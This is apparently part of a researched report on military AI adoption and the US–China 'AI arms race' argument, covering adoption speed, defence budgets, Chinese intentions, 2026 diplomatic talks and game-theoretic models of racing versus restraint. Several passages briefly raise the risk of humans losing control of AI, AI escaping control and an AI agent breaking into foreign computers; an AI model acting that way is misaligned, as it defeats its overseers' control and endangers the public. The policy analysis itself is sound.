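| Ukraine | Drones that follow a target their operator has chosen | Drones that coordinate an attack as a group | The company Saker's 2023 statement that its drone had attacked without an operator |

Russian jamming often cuts the radio link to Ukrainian drones in the last few hundred metres, so on the drones in service, the pilot marks a target and software steers the rest of the way. Amodei calls such weapons "partially autonomous" and supports them. The claims in the last column mostly come from sources with a motive for making them, such as a company with drones to sell or an intelligence service describing an enemy.

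The Congressional Research Service knows of no public evidence that the Pentagon has put Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon. The software in small drones is far simpler, and much of the hardware is commercial. Ukrainian intelligence said it found an Nvidia computer module, of a type sold for robots and cameras, in the V2U.

### Whether military adoption is unusually fast

Civilians used most kinds of AI first, but armed forces could still be adopting it faster now. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that AI is a "normal" technology that will spread slowly, because organisations are cautious, regulation gets in the way and new systems are expensive to fit into existing work. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, says the military is different. He teaches law at West Point, the US Army's academy, and gives three reasons:

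- **Incentives:** even a small advantage matters in war, so commanders adopt tools early, whereas doctors and executives fear lawsuits and losses.
- **Costs:** taxpayers, soldiers and civilians in war zones bear most of the cost of a failed system, so the institution that chose it has less reason to wait.
- **Secrecy:** outsiders can't see the errors that would embarrass a company into withdrawing a product.

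His most dramatic example is Israel's use of AI in Gaza. He reports that AI tools raised the number of targets the army identified from 50 a year to 100 a day. That would be a more than 700-fold increase, though part of it may come from comparing a quieter period with a war. He also points to a Ukrainian programme that lets foreign companies test weapons at the front without waiting months for permits.

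Sullivan disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than his title implies. He acknowledges that they had already set military AI aside as a case with "unique dynamics". His argument conflicts more with Ding and Dafoe's theory that armed forces benefit late from general-purpose technologies.

Some of Sullivan's comparisons don't hold up well. Health care is among the slowest civilian industries to adopt new tools, whereas programmers took up AI within a couple of years. The Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies could cost at most $800 million together, far less than the hundreds of billions in private AI investment that Hegseth mentions in his memorandum, yet Sullivan says no business would accept the losses the Pentagon risked by hiring all four at once. In April 2025 the head of Shopify, an e-commerce company, told managers to show that AI couldn't do a job before asking for more staff,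 though Sullivan writes that the order to adopt AI has no private equivalent. He is right that no single order binds a whole industry.

Secrecy also weakens Sullivan's argument, because outsiders who can't see how well military AI works can't see how widely troops use it either. He writes that the Pentagon has deployed AI tools "to millions of personnel", but having access to a website is far from using it routinely. There is also good evidence that the Pentagon still adopts technology slowly. An expert told Scientific American in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months".

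The 75 years that Ding and Dafoe counted for electricity can't settle the matter yet, because AI has had 68 years if counted from the perceptron but only four if counted from ChatGPT. A language model runs on computers that headquarters already own, so first use is easy, as it was with searchlights. Reorganising an army around it would be harder, more like rewiring a factory. So Sullivan is probably right about first use in intelligence and planning, but nobody has shown that he is right about widespread adoption.

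Several measures would decide it:

- the share of staff who use AI every week for real work, as opposed to the share with access
- the number of units that have changed their training, staffing or procedures because of it
- the time from a model's public release to its first use on classified networks
- the speed and accuracy of units with AI compared with similar units without it
- the same figures for large, heavily regulated civilian organisations, such as banks and hospitals

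If the Pentagon led banks and hospitals on the first two, Sullivan would have a strong case. If it had high access to AI but had changed few procedures, the electricity case would be the better guide.

Hegseth ordered his AI office to track usage, speed of deployment and effect on missions, which covers part of this list. But he also ordered that funding for AI projects depend mainly on those figures, so project managers will have a reason to log as much use as they can, whether or not the AI helps.

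## The AI arms race argument and whether states are racing

In the strategy that set his deadlines, Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI "is going to be a race". *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes similar statements from politicians of both American parties, who mostly use them to argue for moving faster. The researchers who made the phrase "AI arms race" famous had used it to call for restraint.

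### How a warning became a goal

In July 2015 more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. They wrote that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable".

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". People who quote this usually leave out that he went on to say nobody should have a monopoly and Russia would share its know-how. Russia had few leading AI companies, so the remark is weak evidence that it was racing. Putin was talking about AI as a whole, whereas the researchers had written only about weapons.

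In March 2021 a national security commission on AI, set up by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported that the United States was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commissioners wanted federal spending on civilian AI research to double every year, reaching $32 billion in 2026. They opposed the kind of ban the researchers had requested.

In November 2024 another body that advises Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

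The White House made winning the AI race its official aim in July 2025, in an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. The plan opens by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compares it to the race to the moon. By September 2026, President Trump had summarized the argument as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

The prize described in the arms race argument has changed over time. In 2015 it was a new class of weapon, in 2024 it was AGI, and in 2025 it was "the largest AI ecosystem", which was supposed to bring the power to set global standards. Evidence that countries are competing for one of these isn't evidence that they are competing for the others.

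### The argument in full

Politicians rarely state more than the first two of the premises that the argument needs:

1. The United States and China are racing for AI, each speeding up because of the other.
2. Whoever gets ahead will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. China would use that advantage in ways that would be very bad for the United States and its allies.
4. Regulation and other kinds of precaution would slow the United States enough to cost it the lead.
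5. China would not slow down as well, and no agreement could make it do so.
6. Losing the lead would be worse than the accidents and loss of control that haste makes more likely.

**Conclusion:** the United States should not slow down.

The first premise matters less than its prominence suggests. Even at its usual pace, China could overtake a country that stopped developing AI, so showing that China isn't racing doesn't refute the argument.

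But the first premise does affect how harmful a delay would be. If the United States is a year ahead of a rival moving at its normal speed, it can probably spend six more months on testing and stay ahead. It might not be able to if the rival is trying hard to catch up. The fifth premise also becomes less plausible if China isn't racing, because a government that doesn't think it must come first gives up less by agreeing to limits.

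### What military budgets show

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, tested the idea of an AI arms race against military budgets in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). If states were building up unusually fast, their spending should show it. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. In the naval race before 1914, by contrast, Germany's naval spending rose from less than a fifth of its army spending in 1898 to more than half in 1911.

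Scharre still held this view in October 2025, when he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI took roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget. That would have been $8 billion to $9 billion. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomy, but most of it was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

These figures show that military AI spending is small, but an arms race depends on growth. Scharre's two estimates imply that spending grew about 11 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, which is fast for a defence programme, but they may not be comparable because the earlier one covers only research and development. Both predate Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026, so the share could be considerably higher now.

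Defence budgets are also a worse measure of an AI arms race than of a battleship race. Only a navy would pay for a battleship, but private investors have paid nearly all the cost of developing the language models that armed forces use. Two states could therefore race to put commercial AI into their armed forces without a dramatic rise in either defence budget.

Scharre calls the contest an "adoption competition". He thinks having a technology first, or having the best version, matters less than finding the best ways to use it, as armies had to do with the tank. This agrees with Ding and Dafoe's account of electricity, in which the hard part was reorganising the force.

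He does fear one kind of arms race, in the speed of decisions, which could be dangerous even if it cost little. He quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked what the United States would do if its rivals' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Commanders might then hand machines decisions they would rather make themselves, as stock traders did when algorithms began to trade in milliseconds. Nobody can halt a war the way stock exchanges can halt trading after a sudden crash.

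### Companies, economies and armed forces

When people say that the United States and China are racing, they often combine three contests.

AI companies are clearly racing one another. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times tally reported by Tom's Hardware. Not all of that spending is for AI, but the total is more than fifty times what the Pentagon requested for autonomy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) considers a scenario in which four large technology companies spend between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years.

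Most of this money is invested for profit. James Lewis, a technology analyst at CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that company revenue and market share are therefore the best measures of who is ahead. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) describes the contest as a fight for market share among a few large companies, most of them American or Chinese, that people mistake for a contest between the companies' home countries.

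National economies also compete, but one country's gain isn't necessarily another's loss. A hospital in Shanghai that uses AI to read scans doesn't make hospitals in Boston any worse. Countries also depend on one another for AI equipment. According to the Bennett School essay, components make up about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods, and building AI infrastructure takes parts from many countries. The essay adds that talk of an arms race is especially unhelpful to countries such as Britain or Vietnam, because it frames their choice as one between two camps when they need to work out which foreign suppliers they can't do without.

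The contest between armed forces comes closest to an arms race. It meets one part of the definition, because each government cites its rival when it explains its military plans. In 2023 the Pentagon announced a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones, and its deputy secretary said the purpose was to overcome China's advantage in numbers. In a 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" through new technology. The other part of the definition is unusually fast growth in military AI, which is plausible but unproven for the United States and very hard to check for China.

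These contests also overlap. The Pentagon runs commercial models on its classified networks, and the American government restricts sales of the chips that Chinese companies need. A company that releases a better model to win customers may therefore strengthen an army a few months later. This gives governments a stake in who wins the companies' contest, though it doesn't make that contest an arms race.

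### How far ahead the United States is

Lewis points out that past rivals could count each other's battleships or missiles. With AI, there are so many statistics, and so little agreement about which ones matter, that people can support almost any story by choosing carefully among them.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites one of the best-known figures, from Stanford University's AI Index, which shows that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But that period ended in early 2025, and both countries have released far better models since.

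More recent scores show a large gap. In late September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index, a combined score published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 58 points. Xiaomi said that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leading model that anyone can download, had 46.3, about a fifth less. This doesn't prove that the gap has widened since 2025, because the gaps in the two years were measured with different tests. The comparison also leaves out any better Chinese models that can't be downloaded.

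The gap can also be measured in time. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos, its powerful hacking model, within 6 to 18 months. It has urged the American government to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening restrictions on China's access to chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it would profit from the policy it recommends.

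The American lead depends heavily on chips. China can't buy the most advanced machines for making them, according to Ferguson, but it generates more electricity and builds data centres faster than the United States. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### What China wants

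Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that Americans largely invented the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to secure lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

They find it persuasive. They don't see the secrecy and tight technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't obviously talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have a commercial interest in the story and know more about AI than the officials they are trying to persuade.

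China wants to be a leader in AI. In July 2017 its government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan, or about $150 billion at the time. The plan also called for using AI in military command and equipment. In August 2025 the government set targets for AI agents and devices to reach 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These are mostly goals for industry and adoption, and a government could pursue them without believing in superintelligence.

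The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has been preparing for what it calls "intelligentised" warfare since at least 2019. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University estimated from its purchasing records that it was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, including uncrewed vehicles and software for analysing intelligence and predicting when equipment would need repair. The PLA is trying to modernise with AI, but these purchases don't amount to a programme to build superintelligence.

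The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from Chinese companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said AGI would be only a starting point and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder has said his company is pursuing AGI. These statements sound much like those of their American counterparts. The companies don't speak for the Chinese government, but it has a great deal of power over them and could adopt their goal as its own.

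China's habit of releasing open models is harder to interpret. A state that expected the first superintelligence to rule the world would probably not let its companies publish their best work. But open models help a country that is behind, because they attract foreign users and make it harder for the leaders to charge high prices. China's shortage of advanced chips also makes its intentions hard to judge, since a government that wanted to race but couldn't get the chips would look much like one that didn't want to race.

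American behaviour is inconsistent too. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for instance by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions. Supporters say these sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Still, a government that was sure the winner of an AI race would dominate the world would be unlikely to sell its rival powerful chips.

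The evidence therefore supports a limited version of Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim. China is trying to lead in AI and to use it to modernise its armed forces, but there is no good public evidence that its government is racing to build superintelligence first.

### Whether intentions are a safe guide

Defenders of the race argument can reply that public evidence isn't enough. China could be running a secret AI programme, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, or could start one after a single meeting of its leaders. Software is also much harder to count than missiles. If a mistake about China's intentions would be disastrous, the United States may want to assume the worst.

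This reply is reasonable, but it supports watching China closely at least as much as it supports racing. Training the largest models takes huge quantities of chips and electricity, and satellites can photograph data centres, so the United States would have a fair chance of noticing a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It would be much less likely to notice an improvement in algorithms that let a smaller facility do the same work.

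Critics of the race argument reply that assuming the worst could make it come true. Arbel and Tokson argue that when one country speeds up, the other sees the investment as a sign of hostile intent and speeds up too, which seems to confirm the original fear. This is the security dilemma, and talk of a race is one of its causes. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that China may feel forced to race for superintelligence if Americans keep insisting that it is already racing.

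Something like this happened after the false alarm over Soviet missiles in the 1950s. The Kennedy administration built a large missile force even after satellite photographs showed that the Soviets were far behind. In the late 1960s the Soviets rapidly expanded their own force to catch up. Historians disagree about how much the American build-up caused the Soviet one, since the Soviets had their own reasons to want more missiles.

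There is some evidence of a similar process with AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says that Chinese officials regard American proposals to limit a technology as "a trap". The newspaper also reports that Beijing saw American export controls as another attempt to hold China back, so the controls have probably deepened the distrust. But talk in Washington of a race can't have created all of China's ambition, because China published its plan to lead the world in AI four years before Schmidt's commission reported.

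### Ferguson's two races

Ferguson thinks the races are real. He describes two "barely controlled" races, one between about five companies and the other between two superpowers. He compares the companies to rival mafia families fighting over a new drug market, but he is much more worried about the superpowers. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, a shorter version for The Free Press, he compares the superpowers' rivalry to the nuclear brinkmanship of the Cold War.

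Ferguson first argues that China is afraid because the United States will probably reach AGI first and its government has declared that it wants "global AI dominance". He thinks that press reports almost certainly exaggerated how much AI contributed to the American attack on Iran in early 2026, but that they must still have frightened America's adversaries. Mythos could find flaws in software that people had considered secure for decades, and for at least six months China had nothing to match it. He compares this to the four years after August 1945 when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

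China might then act before it fell further behind. Nearly all of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. China might be able to get control of these chips without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and leaving the United States to decide whether to resist.

Ferguson gives more evidence of American actions than of China's responses. He often describes what Xi Jinping, China's leader, could reasonably conclude rather than what he has concluded. He does quote an article by the head of China's security ministry, who called for research into the risks of frontier technologies and special protection for "national strategic assets". That shows concern, but it sounds more like defense than a plan to win a race.

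Ferguson also rejects the usual conclusion. He accepts the first premise, that the superpowers are racing, but wants them to stop through a new détente based on AI arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting their arsenals while they were in an arms race. So one can argue for slowing down without showing that the race is a myth. The case may depend more on whether today's superpowers can reach an agreement and check that each is keeping it.

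### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China held their first official talks on the dangers of AI in Switzerland in 2024. American officials hoped to discuss AI that escapes human control, but according to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese side dismissed this as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. That November, however, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

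Sullivan says that he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but that it wasn't very interested. Mythos changed that in the spring of 2026 by alarming both governments. At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

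In late September, at a second summit in Washington, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The Americans called the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence". But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that a Chinese spokesman kept referring to a dialogue on "artificial intelligence", which he called an "important pathway".

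The channel will need rules about what to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to report through the channel. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two governments could achieve, given their relationship.

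Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent said in November he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. A few days later, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's official account of Xi's remarks was more general. Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi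 Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump spoke against global rules for AI the same day.

These talks are weak evidence against the fifth premise, that China would never agree to slow down. They show that both governments would rather manage some risks together. But the announced agreements concern accidents, criminals and military decisions, and none limits how fast either country develops AI. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise kept building missiles after they set up a hotline in 1963. The Shenzhen understanding would also be very hard to verify, as claims about autonomous drones already are.

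### What the argument has been used for

In the United States, politicians and companies have used the race argument chiefly to oppose regulation. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". He has also said that if America paused for safety, it might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. In March 2025, OpenAI described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" in its advice to the government on AI policy.

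In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. An industry lobbyist argued that a different law in every state would slow the United States in its race with China. The ban didn't become law, but in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and not to create any new federal body to regulate it.

Two months later Trump postponed an executive order on reviewing powerful models before release. He told reporters "We're leading China" and said he didn't want to get in the way of that. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks companies to submit new models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. Leading the Future, a political fund with backing from an OpenAI co-founder, has raised more than $125 million. It argues that AI rules would help China gain "global AI superiority". Most voters seem unconvinced.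 In a poll that Ferguson cites, 76 percent of Americans thought AI needed regulation.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this use of the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says it assumes that a lead in AI will last, that removing rules will speed up innovation, and that faster innovation will make the country safer overall. He thinks all three assumptions are false, and that countries which act on them will end up in "mutually assured deregulation", where each is less safe because of what the others no longer check.

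His case against the second assumption is the weakest. He argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and he cites research showing that regulation usually has little effect on competitiveness. But most of that research concerns environmental rules. Unlike a limit on factory emissions, a requirement to test an AI model for three months before release would delay the product by design. Whether that delay would end the United States' lead depends on how long the lead is and how much of the testing companies would have done anyway.

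Other critics object that calling AI development a "race" cuts off discussion too early. Arbel and Tokson see no reason to treat AI differently from medicines, cars and power plants, which governments regulate by weighing costs and benefits. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, criticised the idea of an AI race in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects similar criticisms from diplomats, technologists and historians. One contributor, the civil rights lawyer Roy Austin, warns of a "race to the bottom" that would erode civil rights, according to the Computer Weekly article *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

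Abiri and others stress that technology companies benefit from the race argument. That is a good reason to check the companies' claims about China, but it doesn't make those claims false. Defence contractors, for example, profited from the Cold War even though the Soviet Union did have nuclear missiles.

People who worry about safety have used the race argument too. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete hard to gain a lead, so that it could use part of that lead to make superintelligence safe before anyone else built it. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead this way. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires a long enough lead and a government willing to stop and use it for safety while its rival catches up.

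## Whether getting ahead in AI pays

Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to get ahead because he thought even a short lead in superintelligence could decide who controls the world. If he is right, racing may be worth great danger. But if rivals can catch up quickly, or if the winner can't control what it has built, a country could win the race and be worse off than if it hadn't competed.

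### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AI taking over AI research. He argues that once AI systems can do most of the work of designing better ones, each improvement speeds up the next, and a country that reaches this point slightly before its rival keeps pulling further ahead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his view that if this happens fast, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive".

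He expected the leader to turn better AI into better weapons, such as superhuman hacking and billions of drones. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, so even nuclear weapons would no longer deter an attack. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits if China accepted rules to stop superintelligence from spreading.

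Another argument for racing applies even if no lead is decisive. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the technology, described it in Time in 2023 before rejecting it. On this view, if careful developers pause, a reckless one will build the dangerous system instead, so pausing only changes who builds it. But this favors racing only if the careful developers' methods work, because a country that doesn't know how to control superintelligence gains little by building it before a reckless rival does.

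Supporters of racing also say that slowing AI down would slow safety research, because researchers need advanced systems to study and could use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as much time to learn from each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

### Technologies that nobody won

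Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that the race for electricity had no lasting winner. Electricity made Thomas Edison rich but didn't give his descendants power over the world, and every developed country now has it. Alexander says much the same about cars and computers. He considers the atomic bomb different because a country either had one or didn't. A country behind in stealth bombers has planes that are somewhat easier to detect, and he thinks AI will usually be more like that.

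Alexander understates how much such technologies can affect the balance of power. Russia's weak electrical industry, for example, affected it in 1914. But Russia was about two decades behind Britain, so its defeat is a poor reason to skip tests on a new AI model just to avoid falling a few months behind.

Alexander makes an exception for AI that rapidly improves itself, since a six-month lead could then become enormous overnight. But nobody would have time to find and fix the faults in one version before the next arrived, so the leader is least likely to stay in control in the scenario where a short lead matters most. He complains that people contradict themselves when they dismiss the dangers because AI is just another technology but insist that the country must not lose the race for it.

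Aschenbrenner at least avoids that inconsistency, because he takes both the fast takeoff and the danger seriously. But if a lead of a few months decides who wins, using part of it for safety, as he proposes, could let a rival win.

Gwern Branwen, another blogger, asks in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* what the winner is supposed to do next. In his example, if the United States builds AGI a year before China, China will know that it can be done, have a good idea how, and start a crash programme. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects, bomb them, license the technology to China, or enjoy a year of rapid economic growth until China catches up. Branwen doubts that a government would carry out the drastic options, and the others don't preserve the lead.

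Aschenbrenner's proposed deal is an answer to this question, but it requires China to believe that it has lost and to trust the winner's promises. In the closest precedent, the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years and neither negotiated an end to the Soviet programme nor destroyed it.

### When the winner can lose too

Grace wrote in Time that one side can get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI. She compares the race to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Everyone could reach it by walking carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might run, and that it would be better to run first because he would be more careful than Bob. Two runners are more likely to break the ice than one, however careful the second is.

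Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race even when racing doesn't benefit them. This answers the common objection that companies and governments are obviously racing. She imagines rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Each city fears that the others will get the treasure first, but the others' hurry doesn't make it wise to bring in the biggest horse.

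The comparison can't show that the horse is dangerous, but it separates two questions that the AI arms race argument combines: whether rivals are hurrying and whether hurrying is in their interest. If hurrying isn't in their interest, a country has more reason to talk to its rivals, because they may be making a mistake that they would be glad to stop.

### An example with numbers

An invented example shows when a state gains by racing. Two states each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, each gets 4. But if at least one state races, a catastrophe occurs with probability *p*, and both states get 0 instead.

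If the rival holds back, a state gets 6 by holding back too and an average of 10(1 − *p*) by racing. Racing is better when *p* is below 0.4. If the rival races, holding back gives 2(1 − *p*) and racing gives 4(1 − *p*), so racing is better at any *p* below 1.

The table gives one state's average payoff in each case. An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice.

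| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | Both race |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Both hold back, or both race |
| 0.5 with one racer, 0.8 with two | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | Both hold back |

When *p* is below 0.4, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. When *p* is above 0.4, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. A state that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race, but two states that distrust each other can still end up racing.

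The last row allows two racers to be more dangerous than one. If one racer brings a catastrophe with probability 0.5, holding back while the rival races gives a payoff of 1, and joining in gives 4 times the probability that both survive. Joining in is therefore worse if two racers bring a catastrophe with probability above 0.75. Restraint is then the best choice whatever the rival does, so neither state needs to trust the other.

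These probabilities are much higher than most researchers' estimates. But the example scores a catastrophe at 0 and losing at 2, a difference that is far too small if the catastrophe is human extinction. Mutual restraint becomes stable once *p* passes 0.1 if a catastrophe counts as −30, and once *p* passes 0.05 if it counts as −70.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument with payoffs meant only to rank the outcomes. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the danger, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a lead may not last. With these changes, racing is no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races. Their case against racing therefore depends on their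 further claim that a state can make its rival less likely to race.

People who disagree about whether states should race to build AI mostly disagree about the chance of losing control of it, how much a lead is worth and for how long, and how sure a state can be that its rival is holding back.

### How bad losing control would have to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how costly a loss of control must be before a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. In their model two states each either pause or race. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A racer that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, which costs everyone *C*. A state will keep to a mutual pause if

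*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*^(−*B*))(1 − *P*) / 0.15 − 1

Here *P* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *B* measures how much racing helps against a rival that pauses. In one of the paper's settings, *B* is 1.5, so racing while an equal rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), the formula implies that two equal states will both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, as in the middle row of the table above. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. A smaller prize makes restraint easier, and with *W* at 0.7 the lower threshold falls to about 0.8.

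A gap between the states can make restraint harder for the one behind. Suppose the weaker state has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause, and a 38 percent chance if it races while the leader pauses. If *C* is 2, the leader does best to pause whatever its rival does, but the weaker state does best to race. A moratorium would then fail because the weaker state wants to catch up.

The thresholds are low for a government that takes extinction seriously, since few would call extinction only 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. But the 15 percent is an assumption. Roussel and colleagues say that researchers' median estimate for extinction is often around 5 percent, though a large share see at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Using 5 percent in the formula raises the lower threshold to about 2.9. The model also ends when one state builds superintelligence, although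 the loser could then build its own and create a second risk of disaster.

Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about the danger is rising, which matters because governments act on what they believe about it. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments founded from 2023. Much of this evidence predates Donald Trump's return to office, after which he made winning the race official policy. Public concern is also a poor guide to what a government will do, as Roussel and colleagues partly acknowledge. A party facing an election within four years may prefer a lead it can boast about during the campaign to a lower long-term risk of disaster.

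### How long a lead would last

The decisive lead that Aschenbrenner describes could require a much larger gap than one generation of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little advantage over one at level 29. In that case, a decisive lead depends on whether a country can get fifteen levels ahead before the others respond.

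Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt the benefits of getting ahead in AI. More computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make advancing the frontier harder than catching up. Followers can also train their own models on the answers of a leader's model. If the leader's security is poor, they could steal the model and benefit from the leader's spending. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies in 2025 at level two or three on a common five-level scale of computer security, where level five means being able to withstand the most capable states.

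Recent events, such as DeepSeek's quick answer to OpenAI's o1, mostly support them. But short gaps between today's models don't rule out a sudden change once AI does most AI research. Rendall and colleagues think this may already be starting, since companies now rely heavily on AI to write their code. If better algorithms alone can drive progress, a leader might pull away before a rival could build more data centres or steal its work.

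Even then, the country would benefit only if it stayed in control of the AI.

### The danger of war

Rendall and colleagues identify three risks in an AI race. A rival may overtake the country that started it. The race may cause a war. And humans may lose control of AI altogether, in which case no country wins. Previous arms races carried the first two risks, but not the third.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the belief behind racing makes war more likely. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might attack it before it was finished if they thought a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres was safer than waiting.

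The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then they wouldn't be racing, and it would have no reason to race either. It could try to hide the project, but the project's size would make that hard. Its rivals might also hold off because they thought they could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. If rivals can steal the work, the lead disappears, but preventing theft gives them more reason to attack.

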